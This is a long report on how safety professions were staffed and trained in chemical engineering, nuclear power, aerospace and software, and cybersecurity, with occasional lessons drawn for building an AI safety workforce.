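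Chemical engineers have argued for about 30 years over whether to teach safety separately or throughout the degree. Ford and colleagues asked departments how well they expected students to master 19 skills, from hazard analysis to emergency response. Departments with a required safety course expected more than those that only taught safety within other courses, and departments that did both expected the most. This supports having a dedicated course, but the survey measured staff expectations rather than students' abilities. In the 44 departments that only taught safety within other courses, only 12 respondents described themselves as process safety teachers, and the others may not have known everything their colleagues taught.

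### Who teaches it

Staffing is still the main weakness. Respondents complained that few academics had worked in industry and that companies were reluctant to share useful examples. "Most faculty are not eager to teach such a course," one wrote. Crowl, the textbook author and one of Ford's co-authors, says these complaints have not changed since 1990, despite three decades of free workshops and materials.

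Ford and colleagues used LinkedIn and university web pages to check the industrial experience of respondents who taught process safety. Those in departments without a required course more often had some industrial experience. Among respondents who had worked in industry, those in departments with a required course had typically stayed there longer. The comparison is weak because the group without a required course had only 12 people, but the researchers concluded that the concern about experience was justified.

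Lack of experience also limits students. One lecturer found that students doing a HAZOP often couldn't think of a single way for liquid to flow backwards through a pipe. They knew the equations for flow, but those don't cover what can go wrong in a plant. The usefulness of a guide word depends on the team's knowledge of possible causes, so many departments bring in engineers from industry as guest speakers.

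Time is the other obstacle. Of the respondents whose departments had no separate course, 24 mentioned difficulty fitting safety into the degree. One department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. The accreditation clause helps anyone arguing to include safety, but a few lectures may be enough to satisfy it.

### The British route

In Britain, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) accredits chemical engineering degrees and awards chartered status to engineers. An accredited degree is the standard academic route to that status, so departments have a strong reason to follow IChemE's guidance. The guidance treats safety and loss prevention as a subject in its own right, in which students should learn hazard identification and risk assessment, among other things. The American clause mentions hazards only as part of designing and running processes.

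British departments seem to have needed safety teaching for accreditation well before American ones did. It helped that Kletz and Lees belonged to the profession that set the British standard. A more detailed standard gives a weak department less room to do the minimum, but it takes more work to keep up to date. Neither system directly checks whether a graduate would spot the flaw in a plant like T2's.

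### Has the teaching prevented accidents?

No published study seems to link process safety teaching to fewer accidents, and the surveys measure only what departments provide. Carter states in *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum* that failure to prepare students has led to catastrophic events, but that claim has to rest on investigations like the one at T2, where poor education was one cause among several. IChemE's *Process Safety in the 21st Century and Beyond* says that the industry has been unable to "demonstrate that process safety is improving".

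Ordinary injury figures don't help much in judging the risk of an explosion, because a plant can go for years with very few injuries and then explode. Chemical manufacturers had two injuries per 100 workers in 2013, half the rate for manufacturing as a whole, but these were mostly everyday injuries.

Serious accidents are the right thing to count, but there are too few of them. The CSB's 167 reactive accidents between 1980 and mid-2001 come to about eight a year. Suppose better teaching cut that by a tenth, to 7.2, and nothing else changed. If accidents happen independently, an analyst with n years of records from before the change and n from after it would need

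0.8 ≥ 1.96 × √((8 + 7.2)/n)

to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. This gives n ≈ 91, so the analyst would need about 90 years of records on each side. If teaching had halved the number of accidents, three years on each side would be enough. But a sudden halving was never likely, because new graduates make up a small part of the workforce and rarely run the plant.

Researchers could more easily test the step in between by giving final-year students from different departments the T2 recipe and cooling system, without naming T2, and asking what they would want to know before making the first batch. The answers would show which students asked what happens above 193°C. Departments have had a compulsory subject since 2012 and a free set of accident cases for even longer, so the test would cost little, but unfortunately nobody seems to have done it on a large scale.

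## Nuclear power: training run by employers and an industry body

Universities taught chemical engineering long before accreditors asked them to cover process hazards. Nuclear power, by contrast, had no university departments at first, so the US government trained the first specialists itself. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the power companies set up a joint body to judge each other's training.

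### The Oak Ridge school

At the end of the Second World War, most people who understood reactors worked at the sites that had built the atomic bomb. *75 years of science and technology*, a short history by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, describes how the naval officer Hyman Rickover attended classes there. He became convinced that a reactor could power a ship, but the Navy would need hundreds of nuclear engineers who did not yet exist.

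In 1950 Rickover and Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's research director, founded the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear work, sponsored it. Physics Today's *New Courses* (1951) gives its purpose as preparing engineers and scientists for jobs with the Commission or its contractors.

Applicants needed a security clearance and a bachelor's degree in chemistry, mathematics or almost any branch of engineering. By 1964 they could choose between two twelve-month programmes, one in supervising operations and one in evaluating hazards, according to Physics Today's *Reactor Technology* (1964). The school taught radiation protection, shielding and instruments, as well as meteorology, which engineers need to predict where a radioactive release would drift. Students could also see several kinds of reactor at the laboratory.

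The school closed in 1965 after training about 1,000 people. Physics Today's *Reactor school closes* (1965) reports that the Commission's first reason for closing it was that universities could now offer master's degrees and doctorates in the subject. Oak Ridge had helped universities develop that ability. In 1950 Clifford Beck left Oak Ridge for North Carolina State, where he started what the university calls the first university curriculum in nuclear engineering. According to NC State's *History of the Department*, his team had no textbooks, and security rules limited what they could learn about reactors.

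Most nuclear engineering departments came later and hired physicists, radiochemists and electrical engineers, since nobody had a degree in nuclear engineering. A new AI safety department would also have to hire from other fields. A country short of lecturers could open one central school for a decade or so, instead of waiting for each university to find its own experts.

### The Navy's reactor training

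Rickover trained designers and operators separately. From 1949 he interviewed engineering officers and sent those he chose to a graduate programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. These officers then joined his organisation to work on research, design and construction.

Crews learned on the machine they would run. The first crew of the submarine Nautilus began training at a reactor laboratory in July 1952, two and a half years before it first sailed under nuclear power. NNPTC's *History*, an account by the Navy's nuclear training command, dates the first formal school to January 1956, with a pilot course for six officers and 14 enlisted men. Rickover wanted operators to understand what to do and the reason for each action.

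An Army engineer who visited the Navy's course recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the first half was academic, covering nuclear science, chemistry and thermodynamics. In the second half, students worked on the land-based prototype of the Nautilus reactor. The Army contracted with the University of Virginia for help setting up its own course.

The military programme also supplied staff to the civilian industry. Oak Ridge graduates had key roles in building Nautilus and then Shippingport, the first full-scale American nuclear power plant, which started up in 1957. Former Navy operators later worked in the control rooms of commercial plants. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the operators at Three Mile Island were all Navy veterans.

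### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then stuck. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. But steam forming elsewhere was pushing the level up while the reactor lost water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

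President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. That October, it reported that a valve failure had started the accident but the operators' mistakes had made it serious. The commission called their training greatly deficient because it included too little on serious accidents, though it might have been adequate for normal operation.

The operators had practised on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not reproduce falling pressure together with a rising water level. Candidates could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing exam and still pass on their average mark. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning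 reached Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the regulator accredit training institutions for operators and that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, but the industry ended up doing most of both jobs.

### How the industry came to accredit itself

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, quickly imposed its own experience and training requirements on senior operators and control room staff, as its *Task I.A.2* records. In December 1979 the companies that owned the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO inspects plants using teams that include engineers from other companies, and it shares lessons from accidents and near misses.

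In 1982 Congress gave the regulator a year to issue regulations or guidance on training. NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of what followed, shows how hard the industry fought to keep control of training. INPO's accrediting board held its first formal meeting in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at a plant in South Carolina. When the regulator's staff proposed a binding rule six months later, INPO's president warned that it would "end the march to excellence". Other industry representatives argued that companies would settle for the legal minimum if there was one.

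The companies also promised that every plant fuelled before 1985 would have ten main training programmes ready for accreditation by the end of that year. In January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill for a national academy that would train plant staff itself. Two months later the regulator endorsed INPO's scheme and agreed not to impose new training rules for two years if the industry kept its promise. By September INPO had set up its own National Academy for Nuclear Training, which ran the accreditation and left the teaching to the plants. Within five months INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

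Accreditation applies to a plant's programme for a group of jobs, such as operators or chemistry technicians. *Accreditation*, an article in the journal Review, describes three steps. The plant first compares its training with INPO's criteria and fixes any weaknesses. An INPO team then evaluates the programme, and an accrediting board decides whether to accredit it. The board includes nuclear executives, educators, trainers from other industries and people nominated by the regulator.

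Plants have a strong practical reason to earn accreditation. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *INPO certifies Southern operator training* reports that trainees for two new reactors in Georgia could apply for federal operating licences once INPO had accredited their training, four years before the first reactor was due to receive fuel. The system is still in use. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* reports that Palisades, a Michigan plant preparing to restart after closing in 2022, gained accreditation in operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering.

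Simulators improved as well. Before the accident, many operators trained on a simulator of a different plant. In 1987 the regulator began requiring each plant to have one that matched its own control room.

### From a task to a tested skill

Accredited plants must derive their training from an analysis of the job, a method called the systematic approach to training. The regulator's staff took the method from the Department of Defense. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later said that basing nuclear training on experience alone was inappropriate. Experienced operators tend to teach what has happened to them, and hardly any have been through a serious accident.

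The US Department of Energy (DOE) divides the method into five phases. A plant might apply them to the fault at Three Mile Island as follows. The time limit is illustrative.

| Phase | What the training staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | List the job's tasks and choose those that need training | Responding to a stuck relief valve is rare and difficult, and a mistake could wreck the reactor |
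| Design | Write a measurable objective and the test for it | In the simulator, at full power and without warning, identify the leak and shut the backup valve within five minutes, keeping emergency cooling on |
| Development | Prepare the lessons and exercises | A lesson on boiling under pressure, and three simulated faults |
| Implementation | Teach | Classroom first, then the simulator |
| Evaluation | Check results and revise the course | Compare test scores with mistakes at the plant |

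The analysis must also establish what the operator needs to know. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure. At a typical operating pressure of 155 bar it boils at about 345°C, so coolant at 315°C is 30 degrees below boiling. If the pressure falls to 100 bar, the boiling point drops to about 311°C and coolant at 315°C starts to turn to steam. An operator who keeps comparing the coolant temperature with the boiling point will notice the danger even if the water level looks high.

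DOE tells designers to write each training objective directly from the task, including the conditions and the standard of performance, before doing any other design work. This prevents an instructor from replacing a test of a hard skill with an easy quiz.

For the test, an examiner could run three faults in random order: a stuck relief valve, a pipe leak elsewhere that shutting the backup valve doesn't stop, and a false gauge reading when nothing is leaking. Someone who has only memorised "shut the backup valve" will pass only the first.

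An AI company could use the same method for a task such as checking that a model under evaluation can't reach the internet. The examiner would leave a different gap in the containment each time. Keeping the list of tasks up to date would be the hard part, because an AI evaluator's job changes much faster than a reactor operator's.

### Peer pressure and insurance

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. After the first 131 training programmes had gained accreditation, some others still lacked it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, promised to name companies that missed their deadlines, and said they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

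INPO more often applies pressure in private. It grades every plant and presents the results at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run company has to face the others. In 1987 the regulator shut the reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's senior management. Early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early.

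Executives have good reason to care about one another's plants. Another serious accident could turn the public against all of them. If an accident at any plant causes damage to the public that exceeds the first layer of insurance, federal law requires every reactor owner to help pay, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor. The companies also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires INPO membership, and a poor INPO grade can raise a plant's premium.

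AI companies lack some of these incentives. In the 1980s most American power companies had a regional monopoly, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An AI accident might damage the whole industry's reputation, but no law makes every AI company pay for it.

### Was the industry judging itself?

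In 1984 Victor Gilinsky, one of the regulator's commissioners, accused the industry of pressing for weak rules on how much experience operators needed. He concluded that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the regulator, arguing that Congress had ordered it to set requirements and that endorsing INPO's voluntary scheme did not meet that obligation. A federal appeals court agreed in April 1990. But when the regulator's staff drafted a detailed rule, the commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive" and a possible threat to successful programmes. The final rule of 1993 made job-based training compulsory, but the regulator had said while drafting it that programmes accredited under INPO's scheme would comply without any changes.

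The best reply to the critics is that the NRC observes INPO's work. NRC's *Task HF2* says that federal observers accompany INPO's teams and attend meetings of the accrediting board. Before endorsing the scheme again in 1988, the NRC also audited training at eight companies with accredited programmes. It can inspect any plant where poor performance suggests a training problem, and it licenses the operators itself.

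That is a decent answer for operators, because someone outside the industry decides who gets a licence. Maintenance workers and technicians take no such exam. NRC's *Annual Report On Training* for 2003 confirms that the regulator monitored job-based training partly through INPO's accreditation reviews, so a mistake by INPO could easily mislead the regulator too. The public can check very little, because INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. In 1992 the same appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

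### Did the training make plants safer?

American plants ran better after 1980. That year they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. The figure was 58 percent in 1985, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. The drop in shutdowns is useful evidence on safety because each shutdown means that something has gone wrong and tests the safety equipment.

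Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation* quotes a training manager at the company who credits its plants' safe operation directly to the quality of their training. Entergy has an interest in making that claim, and the timing does not clearly support it. Output barely changed in the first half of the 1980s, and the biggest gains came in the 1990s, after most plants had accredited training.

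Too much else changed for anyone to isolate the effect of training. After Three Mile Island, plants redesigned their control rooms and rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first diagnosing the fault. They added a technical adviser to each shift, and INPO spread warnings that would once have stayed with one manufacturer. In the 1990s, owners also shortened refuelling stops, partly because competitive electricity markets rewarded higher output.

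Some of these reforms depended on training, because a new procedure is useless until operators have practised it. Operators also learn little from a simulator if the procedures they practise on it are bad. The IAEA warns in its guidance that the effect of training is hard to measure because many other things influence performance. The industry could have learned more about that effect if it had introduced accreditation at randomly chosen plants first, but nobody wanted to wait after Three Mile Island.

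Training and outside checks also missed at least one serious hazard. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, but neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in time.

### The decline of the university departments

While the companies built up their own training, university departments shrank. The national Committee on Nuclear Engineering Education reported in 1990 on what had happened since the boom years:

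| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year undergraduates | 1,150 (1978) | About 650 (1988) |
| Master's students | About 1,050 (late 1970s) | About 650 (1988) |
| University programmes | 70 or 80 (1975) | 57 (1989) |
| Federal fellowships | 129 (1963) | 8 (1981), then 49 |

The committee's report gives the number of programmes in 1975 as both 70 and 80. Doctoral enrolment held steady at about 600 from 1982, but research moved away from power reactors. Less than a fifth of the departments' funded research concerned them, although the power industry was the main employer of the departments' bachelor's graduates. More than a third of the staff were 55 or older.

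The main cause was that no American company had ordered a new reactor since 1978. Students assumed the jobs were disappearing too, but more than 100 licensed reactors still needed engineers. The committee found that the supply of engineers matched demand, and it expected a shortage.

INPO's system did little to prevent this decline, because it prepared people for existing jobs and relied on universities to supply engineers. A company gains from training its own operators, but a professor it funds may teach students who go to work for a competitor. The committee therefore asked power companies to fund scholarships, research and professorships, alongside more federal support.

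Fellowships had already started to recover, though the 49 included students of fusion and radiation protection, so the comparison with 1963 makes the later figure look better than it was. Even so, the number of bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering awarded by American universities kept falling, from about 850 in 1980 to fewer than 200 a year by about 2001. In 2009 Congress set up a larger programme of scholarships, fellowships and grants for new academic staff. Student numbers had by then been rising for several years, as companies talked of building reactors again, so the new money can't explain why the rise began.

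## Aerospace and software: system safety as a specialist profession

The American armed forces got their safety specialists by requiring safety analysis in contracts and leaving manufacturers to find people who could do it, whereas nuclear companies agreed to judge one another's training. These specialists call their work system safety. They treat safety as a property of the whole design, including its operators and procedures, and analyse it before an accident happens. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) covers every kind of loss, including failed missions and environmental harm as well as death and injury.

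Early aircraft designers flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed it and flew again, a routine engineers call fly-fix-fly. According to *The History of System Safety*, this worked best with low, slow aircraft and was unacceptable for nuclear weapons, which had to be safe the first time. It was also expensive. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force had more than ten serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours and lost about $100 million a year, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000).

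In 1946, the engineer William Stieglitz argued that every aircraft manufacturer should have a safety group as important as the group that calculated stresses, because ordinary engineers could not be expected to know everything about safety.

### From crash investigation to contracts

In the early 1950s the Air Force asked the University of Southern California (USC) to study why it was losing so many aircraft and to teach its officers to investigate crashes. USC Viterbi's *Where Investigators Learn to Prevent Accidents* (2019) dates the first class to 1953, while a later USC Viterbi account puts it in 1952. The teachers came from engineering, psychology, management and communications. American officers could get this training only at USC until 1965, when the Navy opened its own school, according to the Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety*. The Army then opened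 one too.

Officers who investigated crashes could do little about a design still on paper. Fixing a design at that stage required specialists inside the manufacturers, and the Minuteman nuclear missile created the first real demand for them. In 1962 the Air Force published a safety specification for ballistic missiles, and that autumn Minuteman's director required the contractor to deliver safety work. *The State of the Science of System Safety* (Banas, 1977) describes Minuteman as the first Defense Department project with binding safety tasks.

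Bell Telephone Laboratories developed new techniques for the Minuteman missile, including the fault tree. The analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose a missile can launch by accident only if two switches both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 trials. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. But if one faulty power supply can close both switches, and that fault occurs once in 10,000 trials, an accidental launch is about 100 times as likely. Finding a shared cause like this power supply takes more skill than multiplying the probabilities.

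In July 1969 the Defense Department published MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all the armed forces. It built on the missile specification, which had already set an order of preference for dealing with hazards. Designers were to reduce the hazard through the design if they could, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on special procedures last. The 1977 edition added categories for a hazard's likelihood to the existing ones for severity, and made accepting the remaining risk a formal decision. An Air Force (2026) supplement is still based on the standard's current version, MIL-STD-882E.

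The contract requirement mattered because companies compete on price. Willie Hammer of Hughes Aircraft told an Air Force seminar in 1973 that a contractor won't do a task unless its contract specifically requires it. A company that adds safety analysts to its bid may lose to a cheaper rival that leaves them out. When every bidder has to include them, that disadvantage disappears. A government that buys AI systems could also require safety analysts in its contracts.

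The Navy first required safety work in 1969, for the F-14 fighter and two other projects. By 1976, about 43 naval air projects included some safety work, according to Banas. Most projects needed only one or two specialists in the government's office and four or five at the contractor, according to the Air Force Safety Agency. At five to seven people each, 43 projects would have needed 215 to 301 specialists. The true number was probably well below that, because the staffing figures are for each project's busiest period and one person could cover several small projects.

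The Air Force handbook also suggests minimum qualifications for the person in charge of safety, which a project manager can write into the contract:

| Project complexity | Education | Experience in system safety or a related field | Professional certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bachelor's degree in engineering, physical science or similar | Four years | Required |
| Moderate | Bachelor's degree plus safety training | Two years | Desired |
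| Low | High school diploma plus safety training | Four years (system safety only) | None |

None of these jobs requires a degree in system safety, so the profession could grow without waiting for universities to create one. Universities still responded quickly. USC started a master's degree in 1964 that led to specialist safety courses, and the University of Washington added a short course a year later.

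Roger Lockwood of USC founded the Aerospace System Safety Society, now the International System Safety Society, in December 1963. The society lists early presidents from USC, the Air Force, Douglas and Boeing. It also published a journal, which must have been useful to people who were often the only safety specialist on a project.

### Reliable parts in a dangerous machine

The F-14 shows why safety needed its own specialists. A few weeks before a live missile test, the contractor's safety analyst found that a designer had assumed the wrong missile path when placing a fuel vent. The missile's exhaust would have ignited the fuel and destroyed the aircraft. As Banas points out, the vent was reliable, well made and easy to maintain, but it was in the wrong place. The contractor's analysts found 133 critical or catastrophic hazards in three and a half years.

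Software makes this kind of mistake easier to miss. The Therac-25 was a cancer radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat shallow tissue with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays for deeper tumours. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

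An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from older machines.

In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment while the machine delivered a lethal dose. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

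According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, the radiation therapy machine's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, n independent uses without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. The Therac-25's record was even weaker evidence about an operator who had become faster with practice, because slow corrections did not trigger the fault.

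AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree that left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification. After a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose early in 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. The first Tyler patient received an overdose the following month.

The Therac-25 accidents are unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that the designers asked for the wrong thing and the program did it. Checking the code more carefully would not prevent those accidents.

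### Leveson's method

To find such mistakes, Nancy Leveson, who is now at MIT, developed STPA, the method that asks when each control action could cause harm.

In 2008, for example, a Learjet 60 crashed in South Carolina, killing four people. Its tyres disintegrated during take-off and the pilots tried to stop. Debris had damaged the sensors that detected whether the aircraft was on the ground, so the computer treated the aircraft as airborne, ignored the command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Thomas, who works with Leveson, said the computer had "operated exactly as designed".

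STPA has four steps, set out by Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*. Applied to the Learjet, they might go like this:

1. Define the losses and hazards. People may die if the aircraft can't stop on the runway.
2. Draw the control structure. The pilots give commands to the computer, the computer controls the engines, and sensors on the landing gear tell it whether the aircraft is on the ground.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. One is that the computer commands forward thrust while the pilots are trying to stop on the runway.
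4. Work out how each could happen. Here, damaged sensors lead the computer to treat the aircraft as airborne.

JASA (2025), Japan's embedded systems association, advises analysts to wait until the fourth step, rather than the third, to ask whether an action is likely. Otherwise, an engineer might dismiss forward thrust during an aborted take-off as absurd and never think about the sensors.

The engineer could then require the computer to check a second source, such as height above the ground, and reduce thrust if the two disagree. But reducing thrust just after take-off could also cause a crash, so the engineer has to analyse the new rule in the same way.

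STPA doesn't estimate how often an accident will happen, and an analyst who doesn't understand the aircraft will still miss things. STPA is cheap to teach, however, because the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is free for non-profit classes to use.

### Safety cases and York's courses

British regulators put more weight on safety cases. Nuclear sites and large chemical plants already had to submit similar documents when an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms too, so more companies needed engineers who could write them.

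The University of York became the main British centre for training such engineers. John McDermid built a research group there on computer systems whose failure could kill people, and from the 1990s York offered a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering. Working engineers could study part-time in intensive one-week modules on subjects such as hazard analysis, software and human factors. Unlike full-time students, they could apply what they had learned to a railway or aircraft project the following week.

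York researchers also developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. The main claim goes at the top, with smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For a train, the main claim might be that the doors can't open while it is moving. One branch could argue that the driver's button doesn't work above walking pace, and another that a separate lock holds the doors shut. If both branches rely on the same speed sensor, a reviewer can see that weakness in the diagram, whereas in a long report it might appear many pages away from the claim it undermines.

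### Guidelines for judging competence

Leveson and Turner mentioned in 1993 that people in Britain were trying to specify required courses for engineers working on critical software. Britain ended up instead with competence guidelines for people who work on safety-related systems, which the Institution of Electrical Engineers and the British Computer Society published in 1999. The guidelines divided the work into 12 functions, including hazard analysis, software and independent safety assessment, and described three levels of competence in each: supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert.

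An employer first decides which functions a job involves and what level of competence each one needs. A manager then compares the person's record with the descriptions of those levels. Someone could be an expert in software but need supervision in hazard analysis, a difference that a degree title or years of service would not show. An AI company could judge its evaluators in a similar way.

The guidelines are not a licence. Employers usually carry out the assessments themselves, and a short-staffed manager has a reason to be generous. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the same professional bodies later published guidance on managing competence, and the successor to the electrical engineers' professional body issued a code of practice in 2016.

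### From software to learning systems

York began a large programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems in 2018, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. In 2021 its researchers published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the component must do. They then collect evidence about the training data, the training, the tests and how the component behaves once installed.

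Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) must stop for a pedestrian. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 16 while braking, or 23 in total. On a wet road it might brake only half as hard and need about 39 metres. The model must therefore recognise a pedestrian 39 metres away in the rain, and the training and test data must include plenty of small, blurred pedestrians. A high average score on clear photographs would be poor evidence that it can do this.

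This calculation works because engineers know where the car will drive and what it has to avoid. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose language model, so AMLAS is hard to apply to one. York's programme became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in 2024, and the university's doctoral centre in safe AI took its first students the same year. In 2025 York researchers proposed a form of safety case that also covers general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan continued that work in 2026 with a critique of alignment researchers' safety cases.

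### Weak authority and empty paperwork

System safety specialists have often lacked the power to change a design. When Banas compared the armed forces in 1977, members of the Air Force's safety groups had to have the authority to make engineering decisions, but the Navy's safety staff mostly acted as advisers. Most of the safety posts required in Navy project offices existed "in name only". Navy projects also had no separate safety budget, so every dollar spent on safety was taken from other work. Banas relied on 25 interviews and a questionnaire given to 20 naval officers, only nine of whom had heard of system safety.

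Safety documents can also take the place of analysis. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, was full of errors and had missed the danger. The manufacturer had left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, just as AECL had trusted the Therac-25's record.

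Leveson warns that standards can make this worse, because some companies feel that following one is enough to meet their responsibilities. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's safety case failed because people did the analysis badly, and that a competent analysis might have saved the crew. That is fair, but it means a regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

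The US Navy has a better answer to the problem of authority. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme in which project managers can't overrule the engineers responsible for technical safety. Decisions must rest on verifiable evidence, which excludes predicted probabilities. Leveson reports that the Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average, but lost none certified under SUBSAFE in the next 54 years. At the old rate it would have lost 18. Chance can't explain that difference, although submarines also improved in other ways.

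The evidence for system safety in general is weaker. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook compares two Navy fighters with fairly similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, which had one, had 5.77. The handbook concedes that this proves nothing, since the F-14 was a newer design from a different manufacturer. It puts the cost of the contractor's safety work on the F-14 at about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft.

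The handbook's individual cases are more persuasive. One safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in a helicopter's radar circuit would command the helicopter to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer checked two other types of aircraft that used the same system, and the Air Force quickly banned certain low-level flights until it had fixed all the aircraft. However, safety staff wrote the handbook, so it won't dwell on the hazards they missed.

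### Few professors

Universities have given system safety much less support than the armed forces and industry have. An institute at USC offered safety degrees until it closed in the 1990s, according to Wikipedia's *U.S.C. Institute of Safety and Systems Management*. USC's short courses for aviation professionals survived and have trained more than 10,000 people. There doesn't seem to be a count of system safety professorships, but the subject has depended heavily on a few universities, such as York and MIT. It falls between engineering, computer science and psychology, so no department has an obvious reason to hire for it.

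Practitioners can do much of the teaching well, but they rarely have time to develop new methods. USC Viterbi reports that its aviation programme has over 60 instructors with professional experience in their subjects, and students can examine the wreckage of at least 13 aircraft. Both STPA and Goal Structuring Notation, however, came from university researchers, who could spend years on them without also having to deliver aircraft.

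## Cybersecurity: designated universities and scholarships tied to public service

The US government has given universities much more help with cybersecurity than with system safety. The National Security Agency (NSA) approves their cybersecurity programmes, and CyberCorps, a federal scholarship, pays students who promise to work for the government afterwards. The NICE framework describes each cybersecurity job so universities and employers can use the same terms.

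### How a university becomes a centre

The NSA started naming Centers of Academic Excellence in 1999 and had approved seven universities by May of that year, according to CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History*. The agency wanted more specialists for the intelligence agencies, and later widened the aim to the whole workforce. By late 2024, over 400 institutions held the designation, including two-year colleges.

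The most general type of centre is for cyber defence. A university first submits one degree or certificate for approval. Under the NSA's *NCAE-C 2025 Designation/Re-designation Requirements* (2025), a first-time applicant's programme must have run for three years and produced graduates. It must also cover a set number of "knowledge units", or groups of related topics. A two-year associate degree needs 11. A bachelor's degree needs 22, of which three are foundational, five are core and 14 are chosen by the university. Every student has to cover every unit, so elective courses don't count.

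At least three of the courses must include hands-on labs. The university also sends in syllabuses, teachers' CVs and samples of student work.

Next, the university has to show that it supports the subject across the institution. It needs a cybersecurity centre with outside advisers, and an official responsible for protecting the university's own computers. Three courses in other departments must include some cybersecurity, such as patient privacy for healthcare students. Reviewers from the NSA and from existing centres then assess the application.

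Designated universities can compete for grants and apply to take part in CyberCorps, according to the CAE Community, but the NSA doesn't promise them any money. They must reapply every five years to keep their status. Their graduates receive a certificate, letter or transcript note showing that they completed an approved programme.

### One job in the NICE framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the NICE framework, which breaks each job into tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. In March 2025, the framework listed 41 work roles in five categories, built from 942 tasks, 631 knowledge statements and 538 skill statements (NIST, 2025).

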